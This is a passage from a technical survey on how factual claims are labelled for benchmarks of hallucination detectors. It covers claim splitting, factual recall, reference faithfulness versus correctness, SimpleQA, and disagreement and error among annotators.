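Neither percentage is a fair estimate of ChatGPT's error rate, because the team deliberately looked for responses with mistakes. The two percentages differ so much because, as in the FacTool dataset, one false claim was enough to make an answer incorrect.

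Unlike the claim labels, the response label does not distinguish false claims from unverifiable ones. Only 53 of the 61 faulty responses contained a claim annotators found to be false. The other eight apparently contained only claims they could not verify. A detector that passed one of those eight would be marked wrong, although nobody had shown that the response contained an error.

Labelling whole sentences is a compromise, since a sentence in this dataset contains about two claims. Sentence labels show roughly where an error is and avoid most disagreements about how to split the text, but they don't distinguish a sentence with one wrong detail from one that is entirely wrong. Of the 16 deleted sentences, 12 were entirely made up, including one that called Trump the second black president. Annotators could repair the faulty sentences they kept by changing or removing the wrong part, which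 required the claim labels.

### Facts that are missing

Precision measures only what a response contains. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England. It reports that she was declared illegitimate and lost her place in the line of succession, and that her half-brother became king. Its precision is high even though it leaves out a central part of the story, which is how she regained her place and became queen.

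A model can therefore raise its precision by writing less, or by declining to write about obscure people. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals with the score. Readers can then see when an answer is very short, but not whether it leaves out something important.

To measure omissions, someone has to list what the response should have contained. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, have a language model extract reference facts from retrieved documents. Factual recall is then the share of the reference facts that the response covers. The model also rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic, and the two ratings combine into a weight:

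weighted recall = (total weight of the covered facts) / (total weight of all reference facts)

Suppose four facts have weights of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, and a response covers only the last two. Its plain recall is 50%, but its weighted recall is 0.5/2.25, or 22%.

Precision and recall can rank models differently. On a sample of 200 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall of six models (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%). It wrote about 60 claims per answer. GPT-4o mini wrote about 38, with nearly the same recall and a precision of 38.6%. A language model made all these judgements, so the figures are estimates.

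A fixed list of expected facts works poorly for some questions. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the example of asking which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient. A good answer names several, but two answers can be equally good without having any dish in common.

A text can mislead through emphasis even if every claim is supported and nothing important is missing. For example, a biography could spend one sentence on its subject's career and ten on a parking fine. Under the FActScore guidelines, annotators should reject a single claim that misleads, such as a statement that Liz Taylor and Richard Burton divorced in a text that never mentions they remarried. The guidelines had no similar rule for a misleading choice of topics.

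### True claims that add up to a falsehood

The order of events can carry a meaning that no single claim contains. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If a text puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence and Amy seems to be to blame, even though all the events are real.

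The team made such stories from 1,303 summaries of books and TV episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote them up as if they had happened in the new order. An evaluation method should then score the true summary above the false one. An automatic version of FActScore scored 50.45, where guessing gives 50. GPT-4o mini, which judged the text as a whole, did best of the existing methods but reached only 64.23. Zheng and colleagues' own method, which also checks the order of events, did better than the other methods that split the text. Human annotators who check each event separately would also miss these errors. They could catch them if the list included claims about order, such as "Amy went out with John before Mike became violent".

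Claims about different people can also merge into one false biography, as Chiang and Lee (2024) show in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. Wikipedia has pages on two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote a biography that gave one Dick Hanley the swimmer's date of birth and the football figure's date of death. Each claim has support on one of the two pages, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% even though it describes a man who never existed.

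Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by 4.6 people on average, and gave models Wikipedia passages that often covered more than one person with the same name. Annotators labelled 100 biographies from each of three models in two ways. They first applied the ordinary FActScore rule, accepting a claim if any page supported it. They then grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, matched each group to a single Wikipedia page, and accepted only the claims supported by that page.

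| Model | Any page | One person's page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The stricter rule puts Tulu ahead of Llama. Llama copied more accurately from the passages, which helped it under the ordinary rule, but it was worse at distinguishing people with the same name. ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. The gaps would be smaller for ordinary names, since the study chose names likely to cause this mistake.

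Matching each group of claims to one person doesn't catch every false connection between claims. Chiang and Lee give the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, so an annotator who receives them as two claims, without the "because", will mark both as supported and miss the false causal link.

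## What a claim is checked against

After a text is split into claims, annotators need something to check each claim against. Suppose someone asks a model which city the River Yarra flows through, and it replies that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. If the benchmark stores only the reference answer "Melbourne", annotators can't use it to confirm the detail about Victoria. An annotator limited to one encyclopedia article can confirm the detail only if the article includes it, while one who may look anywhere will soon find that it is true.

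The same reply can get different labels depending on whether it must agree with a short reference answer, be supported by a chosen source, or be true.

### Two definitions of an error

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied what happens when researchers want to measure truth but label answers by comparing them with short references. Their subject is the testing of hallucination detectors, tools that flag false or invented statements by a language model. They define two labels for an answer:

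- Under reference faithfulness, an answer is an error if it contains any claim that the reference does not support.
- Under factual correctness, an answer is an error if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is false.

A reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, and the two definitions differ only in how they treat such claims. For the question about the Yarra, with the reference "Melbourne", the four possible cases look like this:

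| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | No error | No error |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Error | No error |
| Melbourne, the capital of New South Wales | Error | Error |
| Sydney | Error | Error |

Only a correct answer with a true added detail divides the two. That case is common, because chatbots rarely reply with a single word.

When labels measure factual correctness, "I am not sure" doesn't count as an error because it asserts nothing false. A response can therefore be labelled "no error" without answering the question.

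### Automatic labels for 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues examined which definition automatic graders follow in practice. They took 300 questions from three datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models answered each question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking beyond the reference answer where necessary, and found errors in 401. A second annotator labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271 (Cohen's kappa 0.81).

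The team then labelled the same answers automatically. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order, and BERTScore compares the words by meaning. An entailment model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another, checked whether the reference implied the answer. Seven LLM judges also graded every answer under different instructions. Under the faithfulness instructions, they had to flag any claim that the reference did not support and use no outside knowledge. Under the correctness instructions, a detail missing from the reference counted as an error only if it was false.

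The table shows totals of the published counts for the three answering models. For the judges, the figure before the arrow comes from the faithfulness instructions and the figure after it from the correctness instructions.

| Source of the label | Correct answers rejected (of 499) | Wrong answers accepted (of 401) | Kappa with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 63 | 195 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 146 | 123 | 0.40 |
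| Entailment model | 468 | 6 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 | 0.21 → 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 | 0.43 → 0.72 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 | 0.52 → 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 | 0.47 → 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 | 0.31 → 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 | 0.29 → 0.32 |

Under the faithfulness instructions, every judge made more false rejects than false accepts. GPT-5.4 rejected 76% of the correct answers, which is more reasonable than it looks because the instructions required it to reject anything the reference did not support. Claude Opus 4.7 evidently applied the same instructions less strictly. The study doesn't explain why two strong models differed so much, but anyone who used such a prompt without checking it could have got either model's labels.

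The correctness instructions reduced every judge's false rejects and increased the false accepts. This is unsurprising, since the judge now has to decide whether an added detail is true with no evidence about it in the prompt. Llama-3-8B accepted 260 of the 401 wrong answers, although it had passed a test of six simple cases covering the same rules.

The correctness instructions were also longer and included a decision tree, so the team checked whether the format explained the difference. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, kappa was 0.41 for short faithfulness instructions and 0.31 for structured ones. For correctness instructions, it was 0.71 for the short version and 0.74 for the structured one. The definition of an error mattered much more than the format. Making the correctness instructions even longer brought no consistent improvement.

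A further experiment tested whether added details caused the false rejects. The team took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had a model delete everything except the core answer. They dropped two faulty deletions, leaving 138 answers, and the average length fell from 48 words to 16. With the faithfulness instructions, GPT-5-mini rejected 73 of the full answers (52.9%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Added material therefore accounts for over half of these false rejects.

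The kappas are higher under the correctness instructions partly because those instructions closely follow the annotator's guidelines. An annotator who had labelled for faithfulness might well have agreed better with the entailment model. The human labels are also less certain for long answers. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of the shortest answers and 18% to 19% of the longest complete ones. A long answer contains more details to check, and either the judge or the annotator can miss one.

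### Why word overlap is a poor substitute

In its usual form, the ROUGE-L score is

2 × (words shared in order) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

One model in the study gave the reply about the Yarra in a 19-word sentence. The sentence shares one word with the one-word reference, so its score is 2 / (19 + 1) = 0.10. By contrast, "Treaty of Rome" scores 4/6, or 0.67, against the reference "Treaty of Paris".

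Valjakka and colleagues list several published tests of hallucination detectors in which an answer counted as correct only if its ROUGE-L score reached 0.3 or 0.5. Either cutoff would reject the correct reply about Melbourne and accept the wrong treaty. For the answers in their own study, the best cutoffs were between 0.03 and 0.07, and even with these, ROUGE-L accepted about half of the wrong answers.

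### How the choice of source changes the label

A longer source supports more true claims than a one-word reference does, but it also has gaps. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that names Taylor Hackford as the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't include this, but the film's page does. An automatic FActScore check restricted to Flaherty's page therefore rejects a true claim.

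To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues had three people label 786 claims from biographies with full access to the internet, and took the majority verdict as the truth. They compared these labels with three automatic methods:

| Method | Evidence | Agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% |
| SAFE | Several Google searches per claim | 84.5% |
| BAFE | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if the page does not support the claim | 89.3% |

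FActScore's labels differed from the human majority on about 236 claims. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to its narrow source, but some claims were also hard to check because they referred to "the film" without naming it. Their own method, BAFE, rewrites such claims before searching the web, so its better result isn't due only to the wider source.

More evidence did not always help. SAFE ran five searches per claim by default and did worse than BAFE, which ran at most one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that short search extracts often lack context and that repeated searches add noise. BAFE's web search can reverse a rejection by its Wikipedia check, but it can't catch a false claim that the check accepted.

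### When faithfulness is the right standard

For some tasks, the label should measure whether a given source supports the claim. Suppose a company's annual report gives its staff as 412, but the real number is 421. A summary that repeats 412 is faithful to the report, even though the figure is false. Changing it to the true figure would make the summary unfaithful, and someone who reads it to learn what the report contains needs the 412. Even a harmless true addition can mislead that reader, who will assume that it comes from the report. Valjakka and colleagues accept faithfulness as the usual target for summaries and for systems that answer from retrieved documents, and object only when a benchmark uses it as a measure of truth.

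*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests the two abilities separately. One of its benchmarks tests whether long answers stick to a supplied document, and another tests factual knowledge without documents or search. GPT-5 mini scored 58.3% on the document benchmark and 16.0% on the knowledge benchmark, while o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. A single label for "factuality" would hide this difference and would be unfair to an error detector built for one standard and tested on the other.

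### Claims with no evidence either way

Even with the whole web available, annotators and automatic checkers fail to find evidence for some claims. How these claims are counted can change a score considerably. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, and the evidence supports six, contradicts one and leaves three open. The answer's precision is 60% if the open claims count as errors, 86% if they are left out, and 75% if each earns half credit.

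*FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate label, "undecidable", for claims that its automatic checker can't settle. A claim may lack context, rest on outdated knowledge, combine known facts in a plausible way that no source confirms, or be too subjective. For example, when Llama 3.1 405B called a book "a solid foundation" for learning the Debian operating system, the checker marked the claim undecidable because the evidence was mixed. The smaller Llama 3.1 70B called the same book a guide to the basics, which the checker marked as supported.

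To choose prompts that cause many errors, the team gave each response a hallucination score:

(unsupported claims + 0.5 × undecidable claims) / √(all checkable claims)

The answer with ten claims would score (1 + 1.5) / √10, or 0.79. Dividing by the square root limits how much a long response dilutes its errors. Undecidable claims get a weight of 0.5 because people who checked 570 of them judged 57% factual and 43% not. So claims were often labelled undecidable only because the automatic search had failed.

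People judged 68% of GPT-4o's undecidable claims factual but only 51% of Llama 3.1 405B's, so the same penalty of one half is too harsh on GPT-4o and about right for Llama.

To compare models, the team used ordinary precision, which treats undecidable claims like unsupported ones. On the hardest prompts, Llama 3.1 405B scored 68.6% and the 70B model scored 70.1%, even though the larger model had a lower share of unsupported claims. The larger model scored lower because its more subjective wording produced more undecidable claims. Leaving those claims out could have reversed the order.

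Another checker, Factcheck-GPT, relies on the language model's memory when a search finds nothing. It generally matched the human labels for individual claims more often than the FactBench checker did. But a label based on memory is hard to defend as ground truth, because nobody can inspect the evidence behind it and the memory may be out of date.

The human labels in FactBench can't be used to measure how well the checker separates false claims from undecidable ones, because annotators could choose only "Factual" or "Other", and "Other" covered both. The response labels in Factcheck-Bench are similar. A benchmark for error detectors would be better if it kept three labels and reported results for undecidable claims separately.

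### Claims whose truth changes

A claim about who leads a country can be true when an annotator labels it and false a year later. If the benchmark keeps the old label, a detector that searches the live web may be marked wrong even though its answer is current. Adding a date to the claim solves this when the date is clear from the text. Otherwise, the benchmark should record when the annotator checked the claim, and preferably keep a copy of the evidence.

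Fatahi Bayat and colleagues plan to add new prompts every year and to collect fresh responses to the old ones. This will keep the benchmark current, but scores from different years will not be directly comparable.

### Questions with one stable answer

Benchmark builders can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing the questions carefully. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each question had to have a single answer that nobody could reasonably dispute. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are correct, so the writer had to ask which city or which company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season.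 Writers could not add "as of 2023" instead, because the team thought this would make the questions contrived.

One person wrote each question and answer with a link to evidence, and a second person answered the question without seeing the first answer. The team kept the question only if the answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of these answers as not matching the stored ones. The team traced 15 of the mismatches to the grader, 13 to the third person and 28 to the questions or their stored answers. From those 28, it estimated an error rate of about 3% for the dataset. Some faults were hard to foresee. For example, reputable websites disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and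 2015.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed most of the others for reasons other than error, such as being near-duplicates (119 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded) or relying on websites whose owners restrict how AI companies use their content. When they checked the sources for 1,218 remaining questions, they dropped 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or its sources conflicted. That rate is four times OpenAI's estimate, probably in part because the earlier filters had favoured questions that three models all got wrong, which are more likely to be faulty.

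The revised benchmark also gives an acceptable range for many numerical answers. The target for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and anything from 8,199 to 8,365 now counts as correct. On the same 1,073 questions, this change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4%. But the ranges can be too wide. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the grader accepts any answer within about 5% of 2,111,578.

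Both versions use three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude attempted only about a third of the questions. On the questions each model attempted, Claude was right 54.1% of the time and Gemini 55.9%. A grader with only two labels would have counted Claude's refusals as errors.

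The grader for SimpleQA Verified assesses only the part of a response that answers the question, ignoring the rest unless it contradicts the target. This keeps it from wrongly rejecting true details, but also lets false ones through. For example, it would accept "Melbourne, the capital of New South Wales", which is an error under both of Valjakka and colleagues' definitions.

Cheng and colleagues used a stricter rule in their benchmark of questions about images. A response must include the essential facts on a list written by people, and must not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One response gave every essential fact about a mural but failed because it got the position and colour of the artist's name wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its responses and avoided contradictions in 58.8%, but did both in only 46.9%.

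A benchmark limited to short questions with one stable answer leaves out disputed matters, current events and most explanations. SimpleQA Verified also measures only how well a model answers from memory, since models that can search the web get nearly everything right. Wei and colleagues leave open whether models that answer short questions accurately also write accurate long texts.

The scores can look very different. GPT-4o answered 38% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, yet Zhao and colleagues' automatic checker found support for 90% to 95% of the claims in the biographies it wrote, depending on their length. A model writing a biography can choose facts that it knows, whereas SimpleQA kept only questions that at least one of four model responses had got wrong.

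## Disagreement and error among human annotators

Two people who follow the same guidelines and use the same source will still label some claims differently. Valjakka and colleagues' annotators disagreed on 29 of the 300 answers that both labelled. Reviewers also disagree about programming tasks. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro counted 49 more broken tasks than OpenAI's other reviewers did. A benchmark normally stores one label per claim, so someone has to settle these disagreements, and the best way depends on their cause.

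### Slips, missing evidence and double meanings

Annotators sometimes pick the wrong label even when they have enough evidence. Factcheck-Bench labels as false the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim in *DeepFact* and concluded that it is true, since an abacus needs no electricity. Such mistakes become more likely as people tire. When the same team tried labelling long research reports themselves, they stayed focused for the first several claims and then got worse.

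In other cases the evidence is incomplete, or annotators find different parts of it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 short claims that people wrote by taking facts from Wikipedia and often altering them. Annotators then searched Wikipedia and labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". One claim is that Shakira is Canadian. Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer. One annotator might treat this as a refutation, while another might object that she could hold two citizenships. The guidelines favoured "not enough info" unless the annotator found more explicit evidence, such as a statement that Canada had refused her citizenship.

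A claim can also have two fair readings. A football fan will read "David Beckham was with United" as a claim about Manchester United, but Wikipedia covers many other things called United, including an airline. Factcheck-Bench includes the claim that Lawson was first established in 1975. This is true of the Japanese company, but the brand goes back to an American dairy shop established in 1939. Annotators who choose different readings will disagree even if neither has made a mistake.

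A second annotator will usually catch a careless mistake, and more time or a shared set of documents helps when evidence is missing. If annotators disagree because a name such as "United" is ambiguous, someone has to rewrite the claim or decide which reading counts. Annotators need to record their evidence and reasons as well as their labels, because the labels alone don't show which of these problems caused a disagreement.

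### What the agreement figures measure

Most studies report how often annotators agree. The table compares four of them, including two audits from October 2026.

| Study | What the annotators did | Claims compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorne and colleagues | Searched Wikipedia and chose one of three labels | 7,506 random claims, five people each | Kappa 0.68 |
| Min and colleagues (FActScore) | Checked claims in biographies against Wikipedia | Those that two people labelled | 88% to 96%, depending on the system |
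| *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* | Judged whether supplied search results support a claim | 261 claims, two people each | 78%, kappa 0.50 |
| Niwa and colleagues | Relabelled claims using a supplied passage | 50 claims, two new people plus the stored label | 94% |

These studies can't be ranked directly by their agreement figures, which measure different things. FEVER reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68 on 7,506 claims. Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. If those claims had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, chance agreement was about 38%, and a kappa of 0.68 means that two annotators gave the same label about 80% of the time. FActScore reports raw agreement. Given its label shares, chance agreement was between 39% and 55%, so its raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.73 to 0.93.

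Even after this conversion, FActScore's annotators did not necessarily do better, because their label "not supported" covered both contradicted claims and claims without evidence. Two people who disagreed about Shakira in the way described above would have given the same label in FActScore but counted as disagreeing in FEVER. The audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* let annotators answer "cannot tell from evidence" but merged this answer with "not supported" before calculating agreement.

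Annotators also differ in how much they search for evidence. FEVER's annotators found the evidence themselves, and Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. Expert annotators later searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on a sample of the claims, with no suggested time limit. The ordinary annotators had found only 72% of the evidence sentences the experts listed. Most of the missing sentences probably didn't affect the label. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, one expert added 34 sentences, mostly about his film roles.

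Niwa and colleagues' 94% comes from a recheck in which two new annotators received the passage behind the original label. The recheck tests whether people draw the same conclusion from a passage, but not whether they would have found that passage themselves. The original annotators recorded no passage for claims labelled "not enough info", which make up 29% of the dataset, so it is unclear how the recheck covered those claims. The recheck used only 50 claims, so the true rate could be as low as about 84%.

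The choice of claims also affects measured agreement. For the audit with 78% agreement, two of the paper's authors labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic checker's verdicts. The team drew the claims evenly from four groups, based on whether the checker had marked them as supported and whether a language model had marked them as relevant. Unsupported and irrelevant claims may be harder to label, and the paper warns that the agreement rate on this sample is not the rate for all claims.

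Even within that audit, whether the two annotators agreed more on relevance or on support from Wikipedia depends on the statistic. They agreed on relevance for 84% of the claims and on support for 82%, but kappa was lower for relevance (0.54) than for support (0.64) because the relevance labels were more lopsided.

### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

If a claim is either supported or not, then when two annotators disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 22% of claims, their average error rate is at least 11%, so their average accuracy is at most 89%. The agreement rate sets no useful lower limit on accuracy, because both annotators may be wrong about any number of the claims on which they agree.

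Besides relying on the same mistaken source, annotators may influence each other. In Huang and colleagues' trial, second annotators from a slightly different field often deferred to the first annotator, which raised agreement without improving the labels.

Disagreement can also make labels seem less accurate than they are. If two annotators disagree on about 20% of claims and each claim has one right label, the average annotator must be wrong at least 10% of the time. Yet when Thorne and colleagues reviewed 227 FEVER examples, they found only four wrong labels (1.8%). They found 91.2% of the examples correctly annotated, and most of the faults were in the evidence that annotators had selected. Many claims probably have more than one defensible label, and a reviewer may accept an existing label as reasonable even if another annotator would have chosen differently.

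### Inspecting the labels that models dispute

Like many auditors of answer keys, Seo and colleagues had people inspect only labels that models gave some reason to doubt. Each of their 1,749 items pairs a document with a statement, and the label records whether the document backs the statement. They selected suspect items in three steps:

1. Four language models judged every item. For about 40% of the items, at least one model contradicted the human label.
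2. Three LLM judges examined the model's reasoning. One checked that it covered every part of the statement, one that the verdict followed from the reasoning, and one that each step was sound.
3. The team kept an item only if all three judges approved of the reasoning, which left 344.

Five of the authors then reviewed the items by hand, with two people on each item. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable.

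| Final judgement of the two reviewers | Classification | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, nothing debatable | Mislabelled | 117 |
| Model wrong, nothing debatable | Original label sound | 68 |
| Any other combination | Ambiguous | 159 |

On the first pass, the two reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the items. In 106 cases they gave opposite verdicts on the model's reasoning, although neither had noticed anything debatable. The team reviewed such cases again to remove careless errors, then classified the rest as ambiguous.

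In 38% of the ambiguous items, the document was incomplete or only hinted at the answer. Another 30% had wording that was vague or had several meanings, and 20% required outside knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. In 10%, the label depended on how strictly to treat rounding.

After the corrections, the number of items labelled "not attributable" was about a fifth lower and the number labelled "attributable" was slightly higher, even though 159 ambiguous items had been removed. At least 60% of the corrected labels must therefore have changed from "not attributable" to "attributable". At least among the errors this method could find, the original annotators had missed support more often than they had seen support that wasn't there.

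MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth after the clean-up. Its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4, and two open reasoning models also overtook MiniCheck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. MiniCheck had ranked so high partly because of the ambiguous items, which have no clear answer. Scored against the original labels, it got 30.9 on those items and o1 got 9.4.

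The selection method may also have contributed to its fall. An item could become suspect only if a large language model had contradicted its label, so models that reason similarly were bound to do badly on the suspect items and to gain when the team corrected or removed them. This probably explains why o1 scored far below chance on the ambiguous items. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the comparison, but two of them were from the same company as o1.

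Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their combined rate of faulty or ambiguous items, about 16%, to the original 14 benchmarks. Before the inspection, a language model had removed roughly 42% of the examples as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and the team had balanced the two labels.

### Testing specialists with planted errors

Annotators' accuracy is easier to measure if some of the claims have known answers. Huang and colleagues hid such claims among sentences from deep research reports, which are long literature surveys that AI systems write after searching the web. They recruited doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management who had each published a peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author. Each student wrote research questions from their own speciality, had AI systems answer them, and chose the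 three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set contains 15 reports, so there were apparently only about five specialists.

The specialists labelled about 40 sentences per report as supported, inconclusive or contradictory, checking them against the wider literature and not just the cited sources. They knew that the batches contained hidden test claims and that their full pay depended on passing, but they labelled only 60.8% of these claims correctly.

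Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors. The team took real sentences from the reports and changed them in ways that imitate mistakes AI systems make:

- One sentence credited two findings about antibiotic resistance to two papers, and the altered version swapped the papers.
- Another put the frequency of a resistance gene at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells, which became one in every 300.
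- A third reported that a learner's persistence was among the factors associated with better listening scores. The altered version made it the primary factor.

The team doesn't need to know a field well to use this method, because they only have to confirm that the change introduced an error. The other 23 hidden claims were true statements with a citation and a narrow scope, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person checked each one against its source. When the specialists later saw how the team had made the hidden claims, they agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers.

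The 60.8% score (87 of 143 claims) does not estimate how often specialists label ordinary claims correctly, because most of the test claims were planted errors. Someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%, if either kind of rejection counted as correct. The specialists therefore went wrong mainly by accepting planted errors. They caught between 53% and 73% of these, depending on how many of the true claims they recognised.

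Only about 27% of the other claims in the test set are unsupported. Annotators who accepted every true claim and caught 53% of the false ones would label about 87% of these claims correctly, which is compatible with scoring 60.8% on the hidden claims. Planted errors may also be harder or easier to notice than natural ones. The result does show that qualified, motivated people miss many subtle errors in their own fields, and these are the errors that most need correct labels in a benchmark for error detectors.

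### Three rounds of challenges

After the first, unaided round, the specialists went through three more. In each, an AI agent checked the claims and presented its verdict and evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label. The specialist then decided whether the agent's case was stronger than the case for that label. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% with the first agent, which ran on GPT-4.1. It rose to between 85% and 86% with a better-designed agent on the same model, and to 90.9% when that design was used with GPT-5.

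These gains raise the worry that people defer to a well-argued case whether or not it is right. Huang and colleagues published a breakdown that helps to answer this. Its totals match the first round of challenges, and the percentages convert into these counts:

| Specialist's first label | Agent's verdict | Final label right | Final label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 19 | 4 |
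| Wrong | Right | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 16 |

The specialists accepted 32 of the 40 corrections they needed and gave way to only 4 of the agent's 23 mistaken challenges. Their final labels were more accurate than the agent's verdicts, which were right for 73% of the claims. This is good evidence that the specialists did not blindly defer to the agent. The team's sensible precautions included having specialists label the claims alone first, hiding how good each agent was, and warning that both the agent and the specialist could be wrong.

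But 4 out of 23 is compatible with a true rate from 5% to 39%, and the breakdown covers only the weakest agent. A stronger one may argue more persuasively when it is wrong. Planted errors also make the test easier because a search can often expose them. If a claim depends on how to weigh conflicting studies, an annotator has less to check a fluent argument against. A direct test would attach persuasive arguments for the wrong answer to some of the hidden claims and count how often annotators accept that answer.

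The study also had no comparison group that took a second look without an agent's help, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra time. More worryingly, the procedure triggers a review only when the specialist and the agent disagree, so it can't find errors they share. None of the 16 claims that both got wrong was corrected.

Deference could have affected Seo and colleagues' review as well, since their annotators judged a model's reasoning after three LLM judges had approved it. The annotators rejected the reasoning in 68 cases, so they did not always defer to the model, but nobody knows how many of the 117 corrections they would have made unprompted.

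### Ways to settle a label

A majority vote works well if mistakes are rare and independent. Three annotators who are each right 90% of the time will produce a correct majority on 97% of yes-or-no claims, but if each is right only 60.8% of the time, the majority will be correct on just 66%. Voting also fails when the majority misses decisive evidence. If two annotators find no evidence and the third finds a government page that settles the matter, the third annotator's label should be used.

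Niwa and colleagues had three annotators label each claim. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" took precedence over "not enough info" because it came with evidence. If annotators gave both "supported" and "refuted", the majority decided. These and similar rules settled 98% of the labels, but the annotators did not necessarily agree on 98% of the claims. Under these rules, one person's misreading can decide the label. If each annotator mistakenly finds decisive evidence for 5% of the claims that should be labelled "not enough info", about 14% of those claims will get at least one unfounded verdict.

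Two more people discussed the claims that the rules could not settle. Discussion is most useful when annotators have seen different evidence, since they can show it to each other. It also makes slips easy to correct. But the more confident person may win, and the final label then won't show that anyone disagreed. Keeping the original labels preserves that information.

Seniority is a poor guide to choosing an adjudicator, although a senior adjudicator can apply the guidelines consistently. In Huang and colleagues' trials, faculty members had broader expertise than doctoral students but often paid less attention to fine details. Even a specialist in one branch of language-model research was slower and made more errors when checking a report on another branch. The best adjudicator is therefore someone who knows the exact topic, and for many claims only one such person may be available.

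Huang and colleagues propose keeping labels open to revision. Each label comes with a written rationale, and anyone who disputes the label must submit evidence. If an auditor finds the new case stronger, the label changes in the next numbered version of the benchmark. Scores refer to a particular version. This process deals well with slips and missing evidence, including evidence that appears after the first labelling. The team also tried a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if a human and an AI auditor both agreed. With the stricter rule, accuracy on the hidden claims was slightly higher after the second round and one claim lower after the third, so the two rules performed similarly.

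Revisable labels can favour the model that challenges them. Here, the auditors decide on a model's challenges and then score the model against the updated labels. Every accepted challenge turns a disagreement into a match, so the audit can raise the challenger's score but never lower it, even if the auditor accepts challenges at random. Huang and colleagues' agent challenged the labels in the last two rounds. Running on GPT-4.1, it then scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, against 58.5% for the best conventional fact-checker. Much of that lead may be real, but the agent had helped to revise the labels. The team acknowledges that repeated updates could fit a benchmark to the habits of its challengers and auditors, and plans a new expert audit whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

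### One verdict or the spread of opinions

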